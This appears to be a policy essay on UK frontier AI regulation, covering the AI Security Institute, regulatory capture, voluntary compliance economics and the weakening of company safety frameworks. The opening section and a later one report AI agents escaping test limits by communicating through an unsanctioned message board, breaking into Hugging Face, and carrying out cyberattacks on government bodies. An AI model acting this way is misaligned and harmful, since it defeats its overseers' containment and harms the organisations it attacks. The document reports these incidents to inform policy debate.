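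Much of the danger may arise before a model is released, and a law that applies only from release would miss it. The MPs want enforceable containment, as well as controls on training and on the models companies use internally. In her September letter for the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. No customer was using them at the time. The institute's scientists can advise on containment, but they have no right to inspect it. They would also need to follow any such rules themselves, given what agents did on the open internet during the institute's own tests.

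Mandatory incident reporting is perhaps the easiest of the ten to defend. The institute could open a confidential reporting line without an Act, but companies could still choose not to report. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not solve this problem, because its reporting criteria cover an incident's impact rather than how the model failed, and the institute would receive none of the data. A duty to report serious accidents within a few days would place little burden on developers.

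Research cannot substitute for the most drastic statutory power, which is to restrict or halt a deployment. But a badly drafted power could do serious harm, because it would let a nervous minister keep a product off the market because of one ambiguous test. Parliament could limit the damage by letting officials order a short pause on stated grounds, with a quick appeal to a court, and by requiring new evidence for any extension.

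For open-weight models, any such order would have to apply before publication, because the institute cannot recall a file from thousands of computers. It can test these models and study safeguards that survive tampering. The committee observes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. It is unclear whether a British requirement could bind a developer in Hangzhou, so a purely domestic law looks weakest against models released abroad.

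Parliament and the courts decide questions of liability and redress. When a small firm builds a service on a large developer's model, the developer's terms can make the small firm liable for harm the model causes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have "far too much freedom" to shift liability this way. The committee of MPs and peers wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. A hospital or shop that buys access to a model cannot retrain it. The institute's findings might serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but they do not make anyone liable to the victim.

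The last gap the MPs identified is in protection for whistleblowers, such as the former employees who testified in October. British law already protects workers who take certain concerns to listed bodies, and ministers can add a body to the list by order, without a new Act. That could let staff in London safely take concerns to the government's experts. It would do less for the many frontier researchers who work in California under American contracts.

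### Stale rules and arbitrary thresholds

Two provisions could answer the usual objection to statutory powers, that a law will be out of date before it takes effect. One would delegate technical standards to an expert body. The other is the committee's proposed duty to prevent harm, which need not mention any particular test or model. Since 1974, British employers have had a similar duty to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, and a factory owner cannot excuse an unguarded machine by saying that no regulation mentions it. As safety methods improve, employers must do more, without Parliament having to amend the law.

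The drawback is that a developer would not know in advance whether a court would consider its precautions reasonable, and the judge would have no long record of AI accidents as a guide. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to draw on standards from the International Organization for Standardization on matters such as risk management, testing and monitoring. These would help, but the organisation often takes years to agree a standard, and meeting a management standard mostly shows that a company has a procedure. Somebody would still have to decide which tests a dangerous model should face. In Britain the institute is the obvious candidate, so a good law would make the government more dependent on the institute's scientists.

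Deciding which models the duties should cover is harder. If duties begin at 10^26 training operations, a developer can stop just below that number. Engineers also keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models each year. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but someone has to test the model first. If a high score brings expensive duties, the developer has a reason not to try hard to get one.

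Most defenders of regulation would answer, correctly, that every legal threshold is somewhat arbitrary, including speed limits. But AI has no measure as reliable as a speedometer, so a better answer is to use computing power or spending only to decide which models need testing, and to let the results of independent tests decide which need restrictions. The EU's AI Act has some of this flexibility. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Officials will still make mistakes, but a mistake at the first stage would usually lead to unnecessary testing rather than the loss of a product.

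### Growth and the protection of incumbents

Some opponents object to the regulator more than to the rules. In a Lords debate in June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Harper did not want a single AI regulator, but he supported principles that existing regulators would balance against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another speaker thought Britain's fear of impeding growth had made it squeamish, and pointed out that the government was willing to pass a cybersecurity law covering many sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

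Lord Harper's approach makes sense for most uses of AI, but it is inefficient when the fault lies in the model, because several regulators may have to investigate the same defect. Ritchie argues that a single regulator for the design of the underlying models could reduce the total burden. Ministers have left room for this. Narayan told Parliament in April that regulation should apply where people use AI for the "vast majority" of systems, and that majority need not include a handful of frontier models.

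The concern that licensing would protect the leading companies is more serious. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that government should consider licensing powerful models, and critics saw a market leader asking for protection from competitors. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions in revenue, while a new rival has to pay before it has sold anything. The rival may also wait months for a decision from officials who learned the subject from the incumbents' experts. A licence might also require developers to monitor users, which open-weight developers cannot do.

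The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that open and closed developers were each seeking rules that suited them. It recommended making market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and strengthening governance and transparency in the science ministry and the institute. Capture can therefore happen without licensing, and a voluntary body that depends on a few large companies for access is also exposed to it.

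The common reply is to put duties only on the largest developers. Universities and start-ups that adapt someone else's model would then have nothing to register. This answers most of the objection, but not for a challenger that is about to cross the spending threshold. Having to register and report accidents would be a nuisance for that company, but having to get a licence could keep it out of the market.

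A licence and a power to stop a release both let officials block a model, but they differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under licensing, an overworked regulator delays every model, safe or dangerous. Under a power to stop, the model is released unless the regulator acts in time, which is easier on new competitors but riskier for everyone else. Duties to register, provide access and report incidents would reduce that risk by giving officials earlier warning, and would do little to shut out competitors. The case for these duties is therefore much stronger than the case for a general licence. Prior permission is easier to justify, though, for an open-weight model with a serious chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, because an order to stop is useless once the weights have been released.

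## The case that the taskforce was aimed at the wrong problems or too close to the companies

The government and most supporters of a frontier AI law think the most advanced models may be extremely dangerous and that government scientists should examine them. Another group of critics objects to the government's choice of which dangers to study and which partners to work with.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, among the signatories.

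Critics complained that speculation about catastrophe had drawn attention away from harms that AI was already causing, and that the companies building the models were shaping the rules. After ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, some added that a focus on security had narrowed its work again. The complaints about the institute's priorities are separate from those about company influence, although people often combine them. The institute could study the right risks and still be too close to the companies.

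### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The letter gave everyday examples of harm: an algorithm could cost someone their job, or a lender could profile an applicant unfairly because of their postcode. The signatories thought that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future risks. They also wanted the people most exposed to AI to have an equal say. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had limited the summit to 100 guests because the venue was small.

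The government did change its sources of advice that year. The House of Lords report of February 2024 records that in July 2023 ministers disbanded the AI Council, which had advised them since 2019. They disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September, two days after Hogarth announced his board of AI researchers and security officials. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the peers that the government wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. The institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. One of the programmes the peers cited as a sign of balance, a competition to make AI fairer, was worth £400,000. Other programmes were larger, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the letter's signatories understandably felt overlooked.

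People often cite the Lords report in support of the letter, but the peers wanted something different. They thought the government had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and they mainly wanted it to focus more on commercial opportunity. Their chair, Baroness Stowell, warned that Britain might miss an "AI goldrush", according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The peers also wanted more work on discrimination, but the immediate dangers they stressed most were cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. They called fears for human survival exaggerated, yet they recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought relying on voluntary commitments would be naïve.

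Hogarth defended his priorities in September 2023, when Baroness Harding told him at the Communications and Digital Committee that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose work on embryo research he admired, was a philosopher. Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for 11 weeks, and said he had recruited a GP to speak for patients who diagnose themselves with ChatGPT. He called the rest "a sequencing challenge" and put security first because delay there could do the most damage. His example was the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. It is a good example because patients waiting for treatment suffered from what officials would class as a national security problem.

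The institute has since done some work on wider social effects. Its researchers and academic colleagues tested how well chatbots change political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support in the past year. This work matters to ordinary users, but it does little for someone rejected for a job by an algorithm.

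Ministers leave that person's protection to existing regulators and the courts. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Narayan said that equality and data protection law applied to AI as they did to any other statistical method. A rejected applicant can therefore bring a discrimination claim against the employer if they find out that software made the decision and can show what it did. Narayan conceded that most regulators check compliance only after release, and that he had not seen any analysis of gaps in the law on AI. Baroness Chakrabarti reminded him that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities.

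Neglect of present harms is therefore a fair complaint against ministers, but a weaker one against the Taskforce. Its ten specialists could not have enforced employment law, and closing the team would not have given the equality regulator more inspectors. Critics who argue that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out action on discrimination need some reason to think ministers would otherwise have acted. The White Paper, published before the government began to focus on safety, suggests they would not have, because it ruled out new legislation for the time being.

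Events have also strengthened Hogarth's case for starting with security. In his February 2026 evidence, Narayan called Bletchley "a very insular, elite conversation" and welcomed a move towards the risks people face day to day. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cited reports that agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

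These incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as speculation. But they do not show that AI threatens human survival, and they fell far short of the peers' definition of a catastrophe, which required at least 1,000 deaths in Britain. Breese also points to other kinds of harm, including a false AI intelligence report that could have led to military escalation.

### Influence and regulatory capture

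Regulatory capture happens when an official body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because they can use it to keep out competitors. The House of Lords report also describes less deliberate forms of capture, which can happen without bribery and without anyone noticing. Officials who lack technical knowledge may come to rely on a few company experts, or a group of like-minded people may stop questioning its own assumptions.

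Neil Lawrence told the peers in 2023 that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Stowell feared that exaggerated predictions of disaster, some of them from technology companies, would lead ministers to adopt rules that shut out open-source developers and small firms. Britain has not adopted such rules, but a critic could answer that the companies preferred no law at all and got their way. Either story could be true, but if a strict law and the absence of a law both count as signs of capture, the outcome is weak evidence either way. How the government handled particular people and agreements is better evidence.

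Hogarth's investments were the first test of whether the taskforce was too close to the companies. Sarah Munby, the top civil servant who had reviewed them with him, wrote in October 2023 that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the safeguards, but she would not publish it because it was commercially sensitive. The peers were reassured after a private meeting with her, and said that nothing suggested a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy.

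The peers still thought the public had been told too little. The government had set no deadline for confirming that the safeguards were complete, and the peers recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment. After ministers responded to the report, Stowell complained that they had done too little to guard against capture in key public bodies, according to Computer Weekly. Hogarth seems to have behaved well, at some cost to himself. But his Taskforce existed because companies should not be left to assess themselves, and the department was asking the public to trust a check that outsiders could not see.

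The government handled Clifford's case less well. After advising the Taskforce, he wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. His job at Anthropic covers relations with governments outside North America (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026), including the one he had advised. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told MPs that officials learned of the move on 31 July and in August agreed safeguards that would let Clifford remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. Four days later, after Chi Onwurah objected publicly, Clifford decided to resign as chair, though he was to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor.

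The episode shows that officials accepted an arrangement that lasted less than a week after becoming public. It does not show that Anthropic influenced the institute, because ARIA does not test frontier models. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, Darling (2026) worried that British start-ups would now have to compete with the country's "best-connected AI lobbyist".

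In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies. McDonald wrote to Onwurah on 18 September that he had asked officials to look at how his own department manages conflicts of interest. The institute is now at the centre of government, outside that department.

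People have also moved from the companies into the institute. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become one of the institute's research directors. The institute needs such people because few others know how to test these models. But even if they do not favour their old employers, researchers who have spent years inside an AI company may think of danger as something a model does, and give less thought to what an employer or a police force does with it. Rules about shareholdings do nothing to prevent this, because it is closer to groupthink than to corruption.

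The government's agreements with the companies create a different conflict. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both combine cooperation on security research with plans to use the company's technology in public services, and the OpenAI agreement also covers possible investment in British infrastructure. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre has a reason to avoid a quarrel over its latest model, even if the institute's scientists do not. The agreements are also not legally binding and leave the companies free to refuse a test. According to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026.

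This is good evidence that the government is close to the companies and that its safeguards have been too private and sometimes too weak. There is no evidence that the institute has softened a finding to please a developer, and its account of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents misbehaved in its tests suggests it has not. Capture could still affect which questions the scientists ask, which would be much harder for an outsider to detect.

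### The turn to security

When ministers renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images. Unfair treatment by algorithms had been one of the open letter's main concerns, so its signatories had reason to think the institute's remit had narrowed. The Lords committee had less reason to object, because crime and cyberattacks were among the immediate dangers it had asked ministers to tackle.

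Narayan, who was not yet a minister at the time, later told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the name reflected AI's growing importance to national security. He thought it had probably helped recruitment too, and noted that the institute's new leaders had experience of security assessments. Hiring from the security services makes the institute less dependent on AI companies for expertise, but it brings in people from another close-knit profession that is used to keeping its findings secret.

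The AI Now Institute was more concerned about defence than bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, thought the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. She warned that these models have security weaknesses and that an enemy might extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate such risks, but feared that superficial checks would give the systems "a clean chit" before they were ready.

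The institute does not certify models, but a defence official who wants to buy one could still treat the lack of a bad report as approval. Khlaaf proposed independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" as a remedy. That is hard to arrange for a closed model, because the developer controls access to the system and its safeguards. Without a law to compel access, the institute has to choose between a partnership and a much shallower test.

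### Which problems a regulator would share

Powers like those the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed would address the dependence on goodwill, because a developer could no longer refuse an inspection. They would do much less about the other sources of influence. A regulator would recruit from the same few companies, which Hogarth said were offering researchers ten times a public salary. Stigler was writing about regulators with legal powers, and such a regulator might attract more lobbying than the government's institute does, because a decision to block a release could cost a company a lot of money.

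A frontier AI regulator could have the same narrow focus. The scheme Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023 concentrated on severe risks to public safety, so it would have offered little to a worker fired by an algorithm. But Parliament would at least have to debate a regulator's remit, and ministers could not drop a subject named in the Act just by renaming the regulator.

Several of the Lords committee's remedies would suit either a research taskforce or a regulator, and ministers could adopt them without a bill. The peers wanted the government to publish more about how it manages conflicts of interest, have outsiders challenge its policies, and appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the institute.

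## Why a company would cooperate with a body that cannot compel it

The AI Security Institute has no legal powers over developers, yet several have given its scientists access. Some of their leaders no doubt want the help. But a change of chief executive or a bad quarter can end that goodwill, so a government that relies on it needs some idea of its limits. Economists have studied much the same puzzle in pollution control, where governments have often asked factories to clean up voluntarily and some have agreed.

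### The cost of refusing

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator who asks a firm to cut its emissions and may turn to the legislature if the firm refuses. The legislature might then do nothing, which would save the firm money, or pass a law that costs the firm more than the voluntary cuts would have. A firm interested only in profit agrees to the voluntary cuts when they cost no more than the law would, multiplied by the probability that it passes.

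Cooperation can also benefit the firm directly, for instance by showing its engineers how to save fuel. With that included, a simplified version of the condition is:

*C* ≤ *B* + *p* × *L*

Here *C* is the cost of cooperating and *B* is the private benefit. *L* is what a law would cost the firm, and *p* is the managers' estimate of the probability that refusing will bring about that law.

Suppose government scientists ask to test a developer's new model before its launch. The tests would cost the company £2 million in staff time and security, but its managers expect the findings to save £3 million in repairs later (both figures are invented). The managers would therefore agree even without any threat of legislation.

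The scientists then find that the model gives too much help with cyberattacks, and ministers ask the company to hold it back for three months. The delay would cost the company £50 million a month in lost sales, or £150 million in all. Avoiding a scandal is worth £20 million to the company, and a law would cost it £400 million over the next few years. If the managers think refusal carries a 40% chance of a law, the expected benefit of waiting is £20 million plus £160 million, or £180 million. This is more than the delay would cost, so they wait.

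If ministers lose interest in legislating and the managers lower their estimate to 10%, the right-hand side falls to £60 million and the company launches on the planned day. The managers would still accept a shorter delay, as the table shows.

| Chance that refusing brings a law | Most the company would pay to cooperate | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | £180 million | 3.6 months |
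| 10% | £60 million | 1.2 months |
| 0% | £20 million | 0.4 months (12 days) |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. Only the managers' opinion of Parliament has changed.

The managers' decision depends on how much cooperation lowers the chance of a law. If they expect a 40% chance of a law when they refuse and a 30% chance when they cooperate, waiting three months lowers the chance by only ten percentage points. That reduction is worth £40 million to them, less than the wait would cost, so they refuse, just as they did when they thought a law unlikely. Ministers who announce that a bill is coming whatever happens may therefore get no more voluntary restraint than ministers who rule one out.

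In their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli showed that a regulator and a single firm can always find some voluntary agreement that suits them both. The strength of the threat of legislation affects how much the firm agrees to do. If a law is likely enough, the firm might cut pollution as far as society would want, but this is not guaranteed. A signed agreement is therefore poor evidence of influence, because even a government with almost no leverage can get one if it asks for little.

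An industry with several firms is harder to bargain with. A law would apply to all of them, so each has a reason to let the others do what is needed to avert it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry threatened with an emissions tax if it missed a collective target. They found that a group of firms would still take part while others did nothing.

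Partial participation might be tolerable for safety tests. If three of the five leading developers let the institute test their models, the government learns much more than it would otherwise. But partial participation works badly for delaying releases, because developers that stay out can take customers from those that wait.

### Letting testers in and holding a model back

A developer usually gains more than it loses by giving a taskforce access to its models. Its engineers give up some time, and it risks a leaked secret or an embarrassing published result. In return, it gets free help with its safeguards and can tell customers and ministers that outsiders have examined its product. Most of this benefit doesn't depend on the threat of legislation, so access can continue even if the government has no intention of legislating. Developers can also have enough reason to make small repairs without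 that threat, such as closing a loophole that lets users get round a model's safeguards.

Delay has a much larger *C* and hardly any *B*, and *C* depends on what rivals do. A developer that waits three months while everyone else waits too loses some revenue. If it waits alone, it may lose its lead.

According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. He wrote about slowing down, however, as something the industry must do. He may be sincere about both. Anthropic can grant access without anyone else's agreement, but if it slows down alone, its customers can go to OpenAI.

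In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) quantified this problem by modelling three developers racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Getting there sooner improves a developer's chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Each developer therefore keeps the gains from its own speed, while others bear most of the danger.

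In this model, the three racing developers finish in 18 months. A common rule on research, set to suit all three jointly, would stretch that to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan also tried leaving the race alone and making every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, which lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 54%.

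These figures deserve little weight as forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the developers' competitiveness until they raced at the speed the scenario assumed. The reasoning is more reliable than the figures, and it fits what company leaders had told Hogarth in private, that they had no way to slow down together.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories accepted several layers of safety controls, including independent audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects it not to change the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism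 and police yourselves." As the condition would lead one to expect, the companies agreed to be inspected but not to slow down.

There is some threat behind the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. For a company in California, an American law would probably matter more than a British one. Decisions in Washington, which British ministers do not control, may therefore increase or reduce the institute's influence.

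Giving testers access can still be risky for a company, because the findings might lead ministers to ask for a delay. If such requests usually succeeded, managers would weigh the likely cost of delay when deciding whether to allow the tests at all. Companies may welcome a voluntary body partly because its findings have so few consequences. Access can fail even without this problem. In the same month that Amodei made his promise to evaluators, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

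### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators with legal powers also depend on cooperation, since they can't inspect everything or prosecute everyone. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described how persuasion and punishment can support each other. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the wide base, where they try to persuade companies to comply. If persuasion fails, they send a warning, then seek a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the top they suspend or revoke the company's licence. They move back down the pyramid if the company starts to comply.

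Ayres and Braithwaite thought that officials with severe penalties in reserve could be gentle, because companies would know that defiance could lead to those penalties. But they also thought that managers would ignore the threat if a regulator had only a drastic penalty, because managers know that no politician wants to close a large employer over a minor breach. Adding smaller penalties makes the whole range of penalties more believable, because officials can use the smaller ones without causing a political crisis.

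The institute has the tools at the base of this pyramid and few of those above it. If advice, publicity and a minister's appeal all fail, the government has to ask Parliament for a new law.

A company has several reasons to doubt that ministers would legislate over a dispute about one model. The law would arrive long after the model was on sale, and it would also apply to developers that had cooperated. Ministers want these companies' investment and technology, so the government would also suffer if a developer responded by withdrawing its product. Past promises give the company little reason to expect a law. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's briefing, notes that Peter Kyle said Labour would work to make companies' safety commitments mandatory, and they are still voluntary.

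Cooperation that demands little of developers can further weaken the threat of legislation, even if they don't intend it to. When developers share their models, ministers can tell Parliament that the voluntary system works, as Narayan did in July 2026. A law then looks less urgent, and companies have less to fear if they refuse a more demanding request.

A modest penalty that officials can impose at once may therefore influence a company more than a large one that nobody expects. In the invented example, a 5% chance of the £400 million law has an expected cost to the company of £20 million. A certain fine of £30 million would influence it more, although the fine is less than a tenth of the law's full cost. The fine would still be too small to make the company accept a three-month delay, but it should be more than enough to make it accept a test.

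Segerson (2018) reports in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* that many scholars of pollution control agree that voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat of regulation. The theory leaves out that chief executives care about their reputations and sometimes about the public, and that engineers may refuse to work for a firm they think reckless. Adding all of this to *B* would let the condition explain almost any decision after the fact. It is more useful to look at what companies have done when they made promises that nobody could enforce.

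### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Few people distinguished between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the conduct of careless ones.

The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but did not set an amount. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and the programme did not require outside verification. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled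 nobody in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories had to file with the US government from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level. This let them compare members' progress with that of companies outside the programme.

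Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The difference in pace stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members down. They were more confident that it had not sped them up, because members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while companies outside the programme improved faster. The industry's leaders could still easily have presented Responsible Care as a success, since the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

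King and Lenox thought some firms had joined for protection, because membership made a dirty company look much like a clean one and let its lawyers say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. The evidence is limited because members may have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies, which would make them look dirtier, and because the data don't show whether members had fewer accidents.

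American nuclear power companies had done better with a self-regulating body, according to research that King and Lenox cite. They were fewer and competed less with each other. They also faced a government regulator, which the researcher Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry body twice passed its assessment of a member to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can judge a company's performance and penalise it.

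The comparison with Responsible Care is in one way unfair to the institute's scientists, because they are informed outsiders who don't rely on companies to assess themselves. But they can't impose penalties and have no regulator to call on.

Publicity did have some effect on the chemical industry. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report said his work with Lenox had helped improve the programme. This is encouraging for a body that relies mainly on publication. However, King and Lenox could embarrass the industry only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions. No British law gives the institute similar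 data.

### What companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks with governments, and protecting model weights from theft. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues.

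Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them for all 16 companies. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements.

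The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies most relevant to the institute also had the best records. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they did not make models that produce either.

The pattern partly fits the idea that companies keep the promises that benefit them commercially. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with government, through their agreements with the institute's American counterpart. The worst result was on protecting model weights, where companies averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. That is harder to explain this way, because a developer has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing its model.

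Many companies probably do protect their weights but prefer not to describe how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, so a low score may mean secrecy rather than a broken promise. A high score may not mean the promise changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without it. The scores are better evidence about accountability. Eighteen months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the signatories had promised.

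### The Seoul commitments

The White House commitments contained little that would delay a product. Companies made more demanding commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain co-chaired. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish a safety policy that defined which risks would be intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough, according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

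Twenty companies eventually signed, but by November 2025 eight of them had still not published a policy, which was one of the easiest parts of the promise to keep.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 policies that did exist against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. These standards are harsh for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores. A company may also behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

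The policies were vaguest about the commitments that would burden companies most. Most companies said they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and left the final decision to their executives. No company defined the level of risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, a written commitment the institute would presumably want.

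Several companies also made their caution depend on what their rivals did. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk. Stelling and colleagues worried that such clauses could let standards fall across the industry, because each company that relaxed would give the others a reason to follow. The companies have a point, because if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back its own does less good and gives up just as much. A rule that bound every company would remove this excuse, but no company can impose one on the others.

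Since then the companies have revised their policies and dropped some of the more demanding promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. One of Google DeepMind's warning thresholds had been AI that substantially accelerated research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Its 2025 revision removed the number and the dates. Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

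The most important change came in 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from the third version of its policy. Stelling and colleagues contrast the company's long public explanation with the unexplained changes elsewhere. Still, pausing regardless of what rivals do is the most demanding promise a developer can make, and the company with the highest-scoring policy decided it could not keep making it. Gan's model would predict this decision from a developer in a race.

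The most thorough study of these changes, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them, or moved them into another document or a non-binding section. Companies explained eight of the revisions in some way, but readers could not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes in those revisions from the explanations. Companies were more open about improvements, leaving 52% of the strengthened commitments unclear in this way, compared with 70% of the weakened ones.

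The 75% can give too bleak an impression because it leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. Together, the additions and improvements slightly outnumber the losses. A simple count can't show whether the policies became weaker overall, because it gives a promise to hold regular meetings the same weight as a promise to stop training. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. Two other AI models classified a sample and produced similar overall results, but they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it.

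Zhu found that companies had also loosened some of their less demanding promises. An early version of OpenAI's policy committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version contained only a clause on outside evaluation that OpenAI could use at its discretion. OpenAI listed 12 changes in that version but left this one out. The policy no longer commits OpenAI to giving governments access, though the company can continue to do so for as long as it finds this worthwhile.

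## Whether companies have let the institute test their models

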